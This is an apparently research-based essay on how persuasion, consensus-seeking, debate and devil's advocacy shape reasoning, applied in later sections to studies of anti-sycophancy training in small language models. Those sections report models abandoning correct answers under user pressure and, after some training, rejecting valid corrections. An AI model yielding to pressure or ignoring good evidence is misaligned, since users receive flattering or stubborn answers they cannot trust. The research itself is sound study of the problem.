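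At the end, all the pupils took a test of facts about energy and wrote an essay recommending an energy plan. On the test, the consensus group averaged 6.7 out of 10, the persuaders 5.3 and the lone workers 3.7. The gap between the consensus group and the persuaders could have been due to chance. The consensus group also wrote better essays, averaging 4.5 to the persuaders' 2.9, a medium effect by convention (r = 0.30) that was probably not due to chance. The lone workers averaged 1.9. In the consensus group, 22 of the 34 pupils acknowledged a limitation of their own proposal, compared with 12 of the 31 persuaders. Very few pupils in either group mentioned the strengths of the options they had rejected, although the essay question had asked for them.

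In their conversations, the persuaders also made more assertions without giving a reason, such as "You're wrong!" and "Yes it is!". They averaged 4.45, compared with 2.11 in the consensus group. In one exchange between persuaders, a boy who favoured nuclear power and one who favoured fossil fuels traded objections about acid rain and radioactive leaks until both said they would not change their opinion.

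Felton and colleagues attribute the difference to the replies each goal permits. Someone who hears a good objection can dismiss it, concede it and move on to another point, adjust their position, or abandon it. People who want consensus can do any of these, but people who want to persuade can only dismiss or deflect the objection. They therefore have less reason to think it through, and they may not remember it later.

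But the persuaders' instructions went further than persuasion requires. They included the line "Remember that you must maintain your position until the end". In Walton's account of persuasion dialogue, someone whose claim has been disproved must withdraw it, which these pupils were not free to do. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against persuasion itself and better evidence against a rule of never giving way, which crude anti-sycophancy training might teach.

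Later studies by the same group mostly found similar results. Garcia-Milà, Gilabert and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of argumentative task goal on the quality of argumentative discourse*, sorted the arguments in pupils' discussions into eleven structures, six of which contained a rebuttal. The consensus group scored higher on five of those six. However, like the 2009 study, this one had groups of 31 and 34 discussing energy, so it probably reanalyses the same conversations and shouldn't count as a second success. Felton, Garcia-Mila and colleagues (2015) found that students who argued to reach a conclusion rather than defend one built on their partners' ideas and combined them with their own.

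The most telling of these studies, *Arguing against confirmation bias* (2016), concerns how people read evidence. Constanza Villarroel and colleagues gave young adults graphs that supported their view, graphs that challenged it, and graphs that could be read either way. The participants wrote an essay, discussed the question by chat with someone who disagreed, and wrote another essay. After the chat, those who had argued to persuade referred to the conversation less often than those who had sought consensus, and were more likely to misinterpret the evidence. This is a different problem from leaving out awkward evidence, which a lawyer may do while still understanding it.

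Having an opponent seems to help whatever the goal. In *Effect of argumentative goals in the quality of argumentative dialogue*, 80 trainee teachers discussed an energy dilemma in pairs, with 21 pairs trying to persuade each other and 19 trying to reach consensus. Their written arguments improved in both groups, but bias fell in the consensus group.

### Where the persuaders did better

Younger children show a different pattern. Shi (2024), in *The effects of discourse goals on written arguments in elementary school students*, studied 267 Chinese pupils aged about ten, in eight classes. In five classes, pupils argued in writing with a classmate, passing a sheet back and forth. Three of these classes argued to persuade their classmate, and two to reach agreement. The other three classes had ordinary lessons led by the teacher. Topics included whether parents should limit screen time and whether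 a poor town should build a timber mill. After each topic, every pupil wrote a letter giving their opinion.

On the last two of the four topics, the persuaders were more likely to rebut an objection in their letters, while the consensus pupils were more likely to mention one and leave it unanswered. Between 80% and 85% of the persuaders' rebuttals attacked the objection itself. Only 20–25% of the consensus group's did, and the rest put forward a different claim. The persuaders also used evidence more. In the letters about screen time, 22% of them credited an opposing argument to the earlier discussion, compared with 9% of the consensus group. Villarroel and colleagues found the reverse with adults. Hardly anyone in either group weighed the two sides or combined them.

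*Persuasion versus deliberation* (2026) analyses the dialogues of 168 pupils, apparently the same five classes. The pupils arguing to persuade stayed mainly competitive, while the pairs seeking consensus mixed competition with collaboration. However, the persuaders were better at answering each other directly. The paper recommends starting children on persuasion and introducing consensus later.

Shi thinks ten-year-olds did better at persuasion because they already knew how to persuade people from ordinary life. The instructions may matter as much as age. Shi asked the children to try to convince their opponents to switch position and, unlike the Spanish researchers, did not order them to hold out to the end. With so few classes, differences between teachers or classes may also have affected the results.

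The children's letters do show a weakness in consensus as a goal, since two people can reach it by not pressing their objections. An assistant that aimed for agreement with its user could get there fastest by simply agreeing, which is sycophancy. A developer who wanted joint inquiry would have to reward something other than the agreement at the end.

### A competitive partner with the same objections

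Questions about an energy plan or a timber mill have no established correct answer, so these essays mostly show how well people argue, not whether they end up right. In *The social dimension of learning through argumentation*, Asterhan and Babichenko (2015) used a question from science and had 84 undergraduates in Jerusalem study a text on diffusion, the process by which ink spreads through water. The molecules never stop moving, but many people think they do once the ink is evenly spread.

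Each student solved two problems and then discussed the answers by chat with a partner, who was secretly following a script. The partner always asked the same questions and raised the same objections, but worded them with some students as if trying to win and with others as if trying to work out the answer together. A week later, after adjustment for earlier scores, students with the collaborative partner scored 60.3 out of 100 on understanding, compared with 52.6 for those with the competitive partner. The partner's style accounted for about 7% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. It made no significant difference to recall of facts or to a harder test about breathing, on which most students did badly.

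The chats suggest why. A third of the students with a competitive partner left out part of their written answer when they presented it, compared with an eighth of the others, and a partner cannot correct an idea that a student doesn't share. The students also copied their partner's tone, making competitive remarks in about 13% of their turns with the competitive partner and 2% with the collaborative one.

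Asterhan and Babichenko told half of the students that their partner was a computer program. These students learned more than the others, scoring 59.9 against 53.0, whichever style the partner used. The researchers suggest that criticism from a machine threatens self-esteem less. However, they did not systematically check that the students believed the story, and few people at the time had talked to a capable program, so today's users may react differently.

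### Objecting on instruction

A developer worried about sycophancy might instruct an assistant to object to whatever the user proposes. The nearest human equivalent is the devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan a group favours. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree.

Nemeth describes the first experiment, from 1998, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum. The messages they received were preprogrammed. In one version, a member of the group sincerely argued for a high sum. In another, the same member made the same arguments after the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. When the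 participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while the others came up with more reasons for what they already believed.

The devil's advocate may have failed because nobody thought the advocate meant it. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this on a management problem by comparing a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. All four made the same comments, but only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones. Even the advocate known to believe the position did no better than the other two, because the experimenter had assigned the role.

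The "sincere" dissenter in this experiment was an accomplice typing from a script, so the difference came from whether the group took the objection as a sign that someone had seen a problem, not from sincerity itself. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a person playing a part, because no argument can change the part. Similarly, users who know that an assistant objects to everything can't infer from an objection that anything is wrong, so they may ignore it or, worse, use it to rehearse their own case.

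Nemeth measured the range of people's thinking, not the accuracy of their conclusions, and holds that dissent is useful even when the dissenter is wrong. Such dissent helps a group that needs ideas, but it is less helpful to someone who has a correct answer and wants to know whether to rely on it.

Devil's advocates might help more if their role were better designed. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, describes the evidence on them as mixed and finds them far less useful than genuine dissenters, but says that an advocate should in theory help if the task is to disclose information that the rest of the group lacks. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, has someone spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong. This is an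 anecdote, but it suggests that a more sensible instruction for an assistant would be to look hard for reasons against a proposal and report what it finds, even if it finds nothing serious.

### The case for arguing one's own side

Despite all this, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give the best reason for people to keep defending their opinions. In their 2011 paper *Why Do Humans Reason?*, they proposed that reasoning evolved to help people convince others and judge other people's arguments. On this view, a bias towards one's own side is useful in a discussion. Each person makes the case for one answer, which is quicker than making the case for all of them, and the others look for its faults. The bias does harm mainly when people reason alone or with people who already agree with them.

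Some of their best evidence comes from a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to American students in 1998, 9% of those who worked alone and 75% of the groups solved it.

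Another experiment shows that people judge arguments more strictly when they think someone else made them. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then showed them one of their own explanations as if it were another participant's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own explanation, and they were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong.

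Research on learning also supports opposition. Asterhan (2013), in *Epistemic and interpersonal dimensions of peer argumentation*, reports that contradiction, challenge and rebuttal in a discussion best predict individual learning gains on particularly complex content. Fisher and colleagues concede that trying to win can be a good long-term strategy, since determined opponents expose an argument's weak points. They cite earlier unpublished work in which people trying to win sought out more knowledgeable partners and produced better arguments.

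These findings fit the school experiments better than they first seem to. The Spanish researchers paired every pupil in both discussion groups with someone who really disagreed, so the consensus pupils also had opponents, but they weren't told to stick to their positions. Mercier and Sperber's division of labour also depends on people giving way to good arguments, because a group solves the card puzzle only if those who chose the 4 can be talked out of it. An assistant that argued well for its first answer but never yielded would do only half of what this division of labour requires.

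### From a short instruction to a trained habit

In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned the goals, and both groups had the same materials and real disagreements. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a goal can change how people handle objections even when their knowledge is the same. They also give some reason to expect that rewarding an assistant for holding its ground could affect more than how often it yields.

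It does not show how large that effect would be. A pupil follows an instruction for 15 minutes, knows it is an exercise, and can drop it when the lesson ends. A trained assistant may carry a habit into conversations its developers never had in mind, or may have learned it only for the kinds of question used in training. The psychological explanations don't transfer easily either. People who withhold half-formed ideas are probably afraid of looking foolish, a fear that an assistant's user may well share but that we need not attribute to a language model. The experiment on diffusion, which varied how the partner talked, is therefore a better guide to how a competitive assistant might affect its user than any of these studies is to how training affects the assistant.

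Even people do not always argue the way they are instructed to. Asterhan and Babichenko describe an earlier study in which Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz told pairs of students to argue competitively about natural selection. Pairs of men became more competitive, but pairs of women became more collaborative. In both groups, collaborative discussion was associated with better learning, whatever the instruction. A developer who rewards "collaborative disagreement" would likewise have to read the conversations to find out what the assistant had learned to do.

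## What debate teaching does to those who take part

The pupils in those experiments argued under instruction for a few weeks at most, while members of a school debate team practise for hours each week, usually for a whole school year, and compete for trophies. School debate is the closest most people come to training in how to win an argument, so its effects on debaters are a useful guide to what a reward for winning might do.

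### How a competitive debate works

Most of the American research concerns policy debate, in which pupils work in pairs and spend the year researching and debating one question of public policy, such as arms sales or immigration. At tournaments they argue for a proposal in some rounds and against one in others, so they have to prepare both cases. In each round, which lasts up to 90 minutes, two pairs present their arguments, question each other and give rebuttals, and a judge picks the winner. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews social programmes, the Chicago league takes any pupil who wants to join. Its members practise for three to five hours a week, enter six to eight tournaments a year, and study the judges' ballots to see what they could improve.

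University students often use a faster format called British Parliamentary debating, in which two pairs argue for a motion and two argue against it. The organisers assign sides at random, and speakers have 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed.

Much of what debaters practise would also help in joint inquiry. Policy debaters read difficult non-fiction, judge how far to trust its authors, and take notes that track each point and the reply to it. A pair that has to argue both sides must also look for the best evidence against its own opinion. But the judge decides who argued better, not which side is right, and nobody asks the debaters which case they found stronger. Walton's persuasion dialogue requires participants to withdraw their main claim if the other side disproves it. A debater can concede a small point, but would lose the round by withdrawing the main claim.

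### Whether debaters do better at school

The effect of debate on schoolwork is hard to measure because debaters choose to join. In Boston, pupils who joined a team already had better reading scores and attendance than classmates who didn't, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate debate's effect.

In *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, Schueler and Larned followed 3,515 Boston pupils who debated at some point between 2007 and 2017. They compared each pupil's test scores in years on the debate team with the same pupil's scores in other years, which removes the influence of anything about a pupil that stays constant, such as family background. Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in debating years, about two-thirds of what a pupil normally learns in the ninth grade.

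The method cannot remove influences that arrive at the same time as debate. A pupil might join in a year when she has begun to work harder in general, or because an inspiring English teacher runs the team. Maths scores barely changed, which helps to rule out the first explanation, since harder work would probably have raised them too. They help less with the second. Schueler and Larned report in Education Next's *Resolved* that debaters gained more on comprehension and analysis (0.10 standard deviations) than on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation (0.06), as one would expect if debate itself were responsible. The weakest readers gained most, at 0.24 standard deviations.

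Pupils finish school only once, so for graduation the researchers instead compared debaters with similar pupils at schools that had no debate team. About 80% of the debaters graduated within five years, compared with 68% of the others, and 53% went on to college, compared with 41%. The debaters had all chosen to take part, but many pupils in the comparison group would have declined if they had been offered the chance. Schueler and Larned accept that this difference could explain some or all of the college results.

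Studies of debaters in Chicago found larger differences but used weaker methods. *Urban Debate and High School Educational Outcomes for African American Males* (Mezuk, 2009) found that debaters were 70% more likely to graduate, after allowing for their eighth-grade test scores and grades. *Participating in a Policy Debate Program and Academic Achievement Among At-risk Adolescents* (Anderson and Mezuk, 2012) compared 2,449 debaters of both sexes with 9,730 other pupils from the same schools. After adjustment for sex, age and the risk of dropping out, the debaters scored 1.57 points higher in reading and 0.55 points higher in maths on the ACT, a college entrance test marked out of 36. CrimeSolutions also describes them as 3.1 times more likely to graduate, but this is presumably an odds ratio, since the study used logistic regression, and it does not mean that three times as many of them graduated.

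Graduation is hard to interpret as an outcome in this kind of study, because a pupil who drops out at 15 has fewer chances to enter a tournament than one who stays until 18. Debating may keep pupils in school, but staying in school may also lead them to debate. Education Week (2009) reported that pupils in the Chicago data who debated more gained more, and the same problem affects that finding.

In the largest study so far, *Debate Participation Increases College Readiness*, Ko and Mezuk (2021) compared 1,145 Houston debaters with 34,643 other pupils. To make the comparison fair, they used school records to calculate propensity scores, which are estimates of how likely each pupil was to take up debate, given their background and eighth-grade test scores. Debaters' grade averages were 0.66 points higher, and they scored 57 points higher in reading and writing and 52 points higher in maths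 on the SAT, a college entrance test.

The maths result is a reason for caution. In Boston, where researchers compared pupils with themselves, debate did almost nothing for maths, yet in Houston it seems to have helped maths nearly as much as reading. Debate may make pupils more attached to school in general, but it is at least as likely that the Houston debaters were more ambitious than other pupils in ways their records did not show, and propensity scores can correct only for what is in the records. *The Debate Impact*, published by NAUDL, also states that the Houston researchers partnered with the local league and the national association of urban debate leagues. Both organisations had an interest in the result, though that does not make it wrong.

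None of these studies randomly assigned pupils to debate. The Boston study is still fairly good evidence that debating improves reading, at least among pupils who want to debate. But a reading test can't show whether debaters weigh evidence fairly when they have a side to defend. Schueler and Larned call for research on whether debate helps pupils see other people's perspectives and tell fact from opinion.

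### What an assigned side does to belief

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested how defending a side affects what debaters believe. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four British Parliamentary tournaments, covering 19 motions. The organisers assigned sides at random, and before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same opinions on average, as expected. Any later gap between the groups must therefore come from having a side to defend.

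The researchers questioned the debaters after the 15 minutes of preparation and again after the debate, which lasted about an hour. They asked how likely it was that certain factual statements, each helpful to one side, were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement said that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also asked how likely the debater's side of the motion was to win most of the debates taking place in other rooms, which measures confidence in the case rather than in one's own speaking skill. Accurate answers improved the chance of winning a cash prize.

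After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters about to speak for a motion rated facts that suited it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters about to speak against it did. The gap in confidence was about 6 points. There was no clear gap at this stage in how the two sides divided money between charities. The adjudicators, who knew the motions but had no side, gave factual estimates between those of the two sides, so both had moved, and by similar amounts.

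After the debate, the gap in factual beliefs had fallen to about 5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online tournaments, where the gap in confidence rose from about 7 points to about 8, which could also be due to chance. They could have missed a modest narrowing, but they would probably have detected a halving of the gap in factual beliefs. The next day, after at least one debate on another topic, about four-fifths of the remaining gap in factual beliefs persisted.

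The debaters did listen to each other. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could give for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Their political differences also seemed to shrink. Before the debate, people whose politics suited a motion gave the facts that favoured it a probability 4.6 points higher than other people did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points, although both figures are imprecise. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing the assigned side but not the speakers' politics, which many of them were arguing against. If so, hearing the other side did change minds, but mainly about views the debaters weren't trying to defend.

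Part of the bias comes from a one-sided search for arguments. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they failed to allow for this when they judged the strength of the case. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters, predicted the effect quite well, so it does not depend on people being unaware of it.

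The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among less experienced ones, but both groups were equally overconfident in their assigned side. Practice may teach people to keep facts separate from advocacy, or people who can already do so may be more likely to stay in debating.

These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and are on average about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. Someone who would otherwise have given a statement a 50% chance of being true might give it 53% or 54%. The result is troubling because the debaters knew their sides had been assigned at random, which gave them no evidence about the truth.

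Everyone in the study was a debater, so it shows the effect of defending a side but not the effect of years of debating. The motion also changed every round, so nobody had to defend both sides of the same one. Policy debaters argue both sides of their topic during the year, which might reduce the bias, but the Boston, Chicago and Houston studies did not measure it.

### Arguing both sides and then writing one report

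At the University of Minnesota, the educational psychologists David and Roger Johnson developed a classroom method that uses the exercises of debate but has no winner. They call it constructive controversy. A teacher divides pupils into groups of four and gives each group a question, such as whether civil disobedience in a democracy is constructive or destructive. One pair in the group takes each side. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, set out five steps:

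1. Each pair researches its assigned position and prepares the best case it can.
2. The pairs present their cases, and each listens carefully to the other and takes notes.
3. They argue, asking for evidence, attacking weak reasoning and answering attacks on their own case.
4. They swap sides, and each presents the best case for the position it has been attacking.
5. They stop defending either side, and all four write a joint report giving the best conclusion they can agree on.

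Each pupil then takes a test on both positions. The pupils know from the start that they will have to explain the other side and write a conclusion with the people they are arguing against. So even during the third step, which might look like an ordinary debate, they can use a good point from the other pair.

Johnson and colleagues combined studies that compared constructive controversy with debate, in which a judge decides who presented best; "concurrence-seeking", in which pupils avoid disagreement and compromise quickly; and individual study. The table gives the average advantage of constructive controversy over each, in standard deviations, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

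| Outcome | Over debate | Over concurrence-seeking | Over individual study |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Achievement and quality of decisions** | 0.40 (6) | 0.68 (15) | 0.87 (19) |
| **Understanding the other perspective** | 0.22 (2) | 0.91 (9) | 0.86 (1) |
| **Motivation to learn more** | 0.45 (5) | 0.75 (12) | 0.71 (4) |
| **Liking one another** | 0.72 (6) | 0.24 (8) | 0.81 (3) |

The advantage over debate in achievement rests on only six comparisons. Their results varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.43), so some probably showed little or no advantage.

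The evidence also comes largely from the people who invented the method. Johnson and colleagues say they conducted the studies themselves over 30 years, and some were small. Smith, Johnson and Johnson, in *Can conflict be constructive?*, randomly assigned 84 sixth-graders to controversy, concurrence-seeking or individual study. The same team's *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups* involved 36 engineering students. Outside researchers have used the method too, but their work does not always test the same claim. Vollmer, Gockel and Manser (2025), in *Applying constructive controversy*, took 116 students in 29 teams through the steps. The students reported learning from it, especially those who normally avoid conflict. But every team followed the procedure and the students rated their own learning, so the study cannot show that constructive controversy works better than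 debate.

Concurrence-seeking did worse than constructive controversy on every outcome in the table. This does not contradict the Spanish school experiments, because the pupils who sought consensus there argued with real opponents first. Concurrence-seeking leaves out the argument, so it is closer to what a sycophantic assistant does.

The achievement figures suggest that both the opposition and the joint conclusion help pupils learn, but not that the joint conclusion matters more. Constructive controversy has a larger advantage over discussion without opposition (0.68) than over debate without a joint conclusion (0.40), though the two figures come from different studies, so the gap between them means little. The method also differs from debate in other ways, including the swap of sides and the test on both positions, and the averages cannot show which difference is responsible for its advantage.

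The case for having debaters end with a joint conclusion is stronger when it comes to bias. Schwardmann's debaters faced determined opposition for an hour and remained about as far apart as before, and the format did not require them to reconcile what they had heard. In the Spanish schools, the pairs that had to reach a conclusion together wrote more balanced essays. Johnson and colleagues report that people who argue in a competitive setting tend to become closed-minded and reject their opponent's ideas, and even the opponent as a person. An experiment could test directly whether the joint conclusion reduces bias by giving all debaters the same motion and the same opponents, and asking only half of them for a joint verdict.

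For the joint report, the Johnsons ask pupils for a synthesis, a new position that draws on both sides. This suits a topic like civil disobedience but not a question on which one side is right. If one pair had to argue that the average speed in the earlier example was 48 km/h and the other that it was 50, they could agree on 49, which is wrong on either reading. For questions of fact, pupils would have to ask in the last step what the evidence supports, and be allowed to conclude that one side was right.

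### What carries over to a model

Better argument skills do not guarantee better judgement. Boston's debaters became better readers, but the highly skilled tournament debaters' views still shifted towards whichever side they had drawn. This is another reason to test whether an assistant trained to defend its answers can still tell when an answer is wrong.

Preparing both cases should also help an AI assistant. A language model produces each word from the text that comes before it, so an assistant that has argued only for its first answer is relying on one-sided text when it decides whether to keep that answer. It could also write the strongest case for the user's answer, then judge between the two. To test whether this helps, a developer could give the same question to a fresh copy of the model that has not argued for either side, and compare its confidence with that of the copy that has.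 Schwardmann's adjudicators provided a similar comparison, but a developer can repeat it thousands of times.

Debate may help pupils partly because they make friends, come to school more often and visit college campuses for tournaments, none of which applies to a model. The size of the bias in human debaters also cannot predict its size in a model. A trophy is only one of many influences on a teenager, along with parents, teachers and her own opinions, whereas a developer who rewards a model for winning adjusts the model itself towards whatever wins.

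Everyone at a tournament also knows that the speakers did not choose their sides, and can discount what they say. An assistant's user has no such warning, so an assistant that argues a side as an exercise needs to say so.

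## What anti-sycophancy training does to a model's willingness to update

People who are told to hold a position tend to hold it against good objections as well as bad ones. Researchers can test directly whether training has the same effect on language models by training a model to resist pressure, then showing it good evidence that one of its answers is wrong. Most of these tests used small open-weight models. The results show that the training can make a model much less willing to accept corrections, but that it doesn't have to.

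### A test with two rates

Ma and colleagues ran the fullest test. A model first answers a question on its own, then receives one of three messages. The pressure message suggests a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?" The evidence message supplies a reference note that supports the right answer. The last message contains the same note, but the user presents it as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think". The researchers then calculated two rates:

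Unsupported yielding = right answers that become wrong after pressure ÷ all answers that were right at first

Rational updating = wrong answers that become right after evidence ÷ all answers that were wrong at first

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly but abandons 150 of those answers under pressure. Its rate of unsupported yielding is 25%. If evidence leads it to correct 300 of the 400 answers it first got wrong, its rate of rational updating is 75%. A model that never changes an answer scores zero on both.

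The questions came from four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers obscure people and places, AQuA contains mathematical word problems, and EX-FEVER contains claims to be judged true or false. The notes came from Wikipedia or from explanations supplied with the datasets. They always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted anything formatted as a reference note would do well, and the test cannot show whether a model can tell good evidence from bad.

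Before any training, the four models had these average rates, in per cent:

| Model | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3 resisted pressure far better than the other three models and was only a little worse at updating. All four updated less when the note was phrased as the user's opinion. That may be partly reasonable, since "I think" signals doubt.

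### What the training changed

Ma and colleagues trained the models by direct preference optimisation, using pairs of answers based on each model's own behaviour. In the anti-pressure pairs, the better answer kept a correct claim when the user pushed back. In the updating pairs, the better answer adopted the correct claim in response to evidence. They trained three versions of each model, one on anti-pressure pairs, one on updating pairs, and one on both.

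The clearest trade-off appeared in Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER. After anti-pressure training, its unsupported yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rational updating also fell, by 53.7 points with the reference note and 48.9 points with the user's version. These changes come from held-out test questions and the rates in the table come from a different set, so adding them would not give the rates after training. The true-or-false format may have made the loss worse, because a model with only two answers to choose from can learn to keep its first one without learning anything about evidence.

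On PopQA, the same model's yielding fell by 41.9 points, while its updating rose by 9.6 points with the note and 11.3 with the user's version. Its first-attempt accuracy also rose by 7.8 points. So the same method produced something like stubbornness in this model on one dataset and better judgement on another.

Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of the four models and four datasets. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse, and Ma and colleagues count any such loss as a trade-off, however small. In three of the nine, the larger loss was 3 points or less, which could easily be chance. In five, it was more than 15 points. Serious losses of updating were therefore common, but they occurred in fewer than half of the combinations where the training reduced yielding.

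In the other four combinations, all with Qwen3, the training increased yielding on every dataset, by between 4.5 and 17.4 points. Qwen3 had little room to improve, since before the training it abandoned only 6.1% of its right answers under pressure on PopQA and 3.9% on AQuA. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the better answers, yielding fell on three datasets, but by no more than 6.8 points. The first method might do more harm than good when a model already resists pressure.

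Training on the updating pairs alone could instead make a model too willing to change its answer. On AQuA, Llama-3.1-8B became 15.0 points more likely to correct itself after reading a reference note, but also 11.7 points more likely to give in to pressure.

Training on both kinds of pair worked better. On EX-FEVER, where Llama-3.1-8B had lost so much, its yielding now fell by 26.4 points, while its updating rose by 0.9 points with the note and 9.7 with the user's version. Nine of the 16 combinations improved on all three measures. The other seven still showed a trade-off, including three of the four with Qwen3, and Ma and colleagues rightly stress these failures. But the success of joint training on EX-FEVER suggests that much of the original damage came from training only on examples where the model should hold firm.

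### Accepting a correct suggestion

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* reports a different kind of test. The researchers took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each one again, with a user who suggested the right answer but added, "I am not sure". The table shows the percentage of suggestions that three models, each with about seven billion parameters, accepted.

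| Method | LLaMA2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning against sycophancy** | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |
| **Reinforcement learning on final answers (GRPO)** | 47.8 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| **A prompt to think step by step** | 75.2 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| **SMART, the researchers' own method** | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.6 |

The models fine-tuned on artificial examples that encouraged them to disagree with users' mistakes also rejected most of the correct suggestions. But the researchers give no figures for models without this fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much of the reluctance it caused. The test also differs from Ma and colleagues' measure of rational updating because the user offers no evidence, so the suggestion is a reason for the model to check its answer but doesn't prove that the user is right.

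A model that agreed with everything would score 100% on this test, so the results mean little without a measure of resistance to wrong suggestions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, untreated Qwen2.5 was right only 11.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% when nobody misled it. A prompt to think step by step lowered the 11.5% to 7.5%, while fine-tuning against sycophancy raised it to 21.6% and SMART raised it to 50.3%. Thinking step by step had evidently made Qwen2.5 more likely to accept the user's suggestions, whether right or wrong, while SMART helped it distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

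SMART trains the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In the first stage, a search program has the model write many different chains of reasoning for each question, and explores more branches at points where the model is unsure how to continue. Each step earns a reward equal to the reduction in the model's uncertainty about the correct answer:

reward for step t = H(before step t) − H(after step t)

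Here H is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. A step that repeats the user's opinion should get little reward unless it brings the model closer to the truth. In the second stage, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce chains with a high total reward. That total includes an additional reward if the final answer is correct.

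This is the best evidence that training can make a model both harder to mislead and willing to accept corrections. Its main weakness is that some of the improvement depends on familiar wording. LLaMA2's accuracy under challenge was 51.6% when the user's objection used the wording from training, but 38.9% when it was rephrased. The method also needs questions with known answers, because the rewards depend on them.

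### Why resisting and updating are hard to separate

Training a model to stop giving in to pressure could damage its ability to update on evidence if both behaviours rely on the same internal parts. To look for shared parts, Ma and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and their neurons, which process it further. They estimated how much each head and neuron changed the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, measured as log(p(right) ÷ p(wrong)), once after a pressure message and once after evidence.

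On TruthfulQA, of the 50 neurons with the most influence after pressure, 32 to 45 were also among the 50 with the most influence after evidence, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 out of 50. Two random sets of 50 neurons would almost never share any. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' activations in similar directions. The average cosine between the two shifts ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

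One objection is that some neurons may help the model write any answer at all. They would appear in both sets even if the model handled pressure and evidence differently, and a comparison with random neurons can't rule this out. Shapira and colleagues provide a better control in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They searched two open models for the 1,000 weights that most supported sycophancy, then for those that supported accepting claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the weights were the same in Qwen2.5-7B and 39% in Llama-3.1-8B. A search based on ordinary factual questions, with no claims from anyone, found only about 1% of the same weights. Repeating the sycophancy search with new examples recovered 70% of the original sycophancy weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama. The overlap therefore reflects much more than the ability to recall facts, but it is only partial, so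 it may be possible to change one behaviour without the other.

Setting the 1,000 sycophancy weights to zero, out of billions in each model, reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in to a user's challenge from 84.7% to 48.6% and hardly changed its scores on general tests. But the model also became less responsive to good corrections. When it was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86, compared with 6.14 before the change. This means the correction multiplied the odds by about 17 instead of about 460. The effect of a user's wrong claim fell by a smaller proportion, from 5.59 to 3.63, so in this respect the change did more harm than good. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the user's wrong claims lost proportionally more influence than the reliable source's correct ones.

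Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by steering. They took the direction associated with yielding and removed the part that pointed along the direction associated with updating, then did the reverse. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. Separating the directions increased the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points. Because the test had only 120 questions, this means the model kept about five more right answers under pressure, corrected three more wrong ones with the note, and corrected one more with the user's version.

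### Evidence from larger commercial models

Shapira and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5). They could vary who made a claim and who would see the answer, but not retrain these models or remove their weights.

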